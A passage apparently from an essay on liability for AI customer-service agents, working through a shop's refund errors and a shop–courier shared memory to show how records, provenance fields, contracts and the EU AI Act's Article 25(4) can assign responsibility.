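| The harness loaded last month's ledger, with a limit of 500 euros | Software operator | A check that the ledger is current |
| The ledger was current, but the manager had typed 400 instead of 200 | Manager | A request to confirm the new limit |
| A lesson in memory told the agent to match any amount the customer mentions | Memory maintainer | A review of the lesson against the refund rules |
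| The correct cap was in the context, and the model offered 400 euros anyway | Usually the software operator | A tool that checks each offer before the customer sees it |

In the last row, the operator answers for the model's mistake because models don't always follow the rules in their context, and an operator that relies on those rules alone takes a known risk. The model provider can't know the shop's refund cap, but it should answer if it hid a fault it knew about, or if it replaced the model without notice and the new version follows rules less reliably.

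An action often has more than one cause. Suppose the log shows that the context contained both the correct cap and the bad lesson. The shop can rerun the session with and without the lesson. If the model offers 400 euros much more often with the lesson, the maintainer should bear most of the cost, and the operator should bear some of it for letting an unchecked offer reach the customer.

The manager typed the wrong number in only one of the four cases. In the others she set the right cap and never saw the chat, so blaming her would put her in Elish's crumple zone. Even when she mistyped the cap, the shop should ask why its software accepted a doubled cap without requiring confirmation.

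Arbel and colleagues warn that everyone who builds or uses AI agents risks liability and would therefore prefer their agents' actions to be hard to trace. An operator whose harness loaded the wrong ledger, for example, has a reason to lose the log that shows the mistake. The shop can counter that incentive in its contracts by assigning each record to one party and making that party pay as much for failing to produce the record as it would for admitting the fault.

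### When two companies share a memory

Suppose the shop and its courier share a memory, hosted by a third company, so their agents can coordinate returns. On Thursday morning the courier's agent writes: "Order 5120: customer refused inspection, damage claim doubtful." An hour later the shop's agent reads this and refuses the customer a refund of 180 euros. In fact she wasn't at home when the driver came. The courier corrects the entry on Friday, but the shop's harness is still using its own copy of the old one, and on Saturday the shop's agent refuses her the refund again.

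Within one company, it might be enough to know which session wrote the entry. Here the record has to show which company made the claim, what the other company was entitled to do with it, and when each of them learned that it was wrong:

| Added field | Content for order 5120 | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Courier, with its digital signature | Who made the claim |
| Evidence | Driver's form, no photograph | Whether the claim deserved trust |
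| Permitted use | Planning another collection | Whether the courier offered it as a basis for refunds |
| Acceptance | Shop's software operator, Thursday 09:10, version 1 | Who let it influence the shop's agent |
| Use | Shop, refund refused, Thursday 10:05, version 1 | Which decisions need a second look |
| Correction | Courier, version 2, Friday 16:00 | When the author put it right |
| Notice | Received by the shop, Friday 16:01 | When the shop could have acted |
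| Changes by the host | None | Whether merging or summarising altered the claim |

The customer can still claim from the shop, which refused her. Between the companies, the courier is responsible for the false statement. But the courier offered the entry only for planning collections, and the shop let its agent use it to decide a refund, so the shop bears much of the responsibility for Thursday's refusal. If the permitted use had included refunds, the courier would bear most of the cost. Saturday's refusal is the shop's fault in either case, since the correction had arrived on Friday. If the courier had written "may have refused inspection" and the host's software had shortened this to "refused inspection", the host would be responsible for the change.

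The use field matters most after a correction, when it lets the host tell the shop exactly which refusals relied on version 1 so that the shop can reopen them. Each company should keep its own signed copy of these entries, because whoever controls the only copy could delete evidence, as one organisation did in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town.

The AI Act appears to have no rule specifically for memory that companies share. The closest is Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act, and since the amendments a breach can lead to a fine. A hosted memory could count as such a service. But the article doesn't cover two deployers who only exchange lessons, mostly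 exempts free open-source tools, and doesn't mention authorship or corrections.

The shop and the courier therefore have to agree on these points themselves, including how quickly each must pass on a correction and who pays for decisions made in the meantime. The shop also needs the right to keep every version of the courier's entries that its agent used when the contract ends. If the courier took them away, the shop could no longer show why it refused the refund on order 5120.
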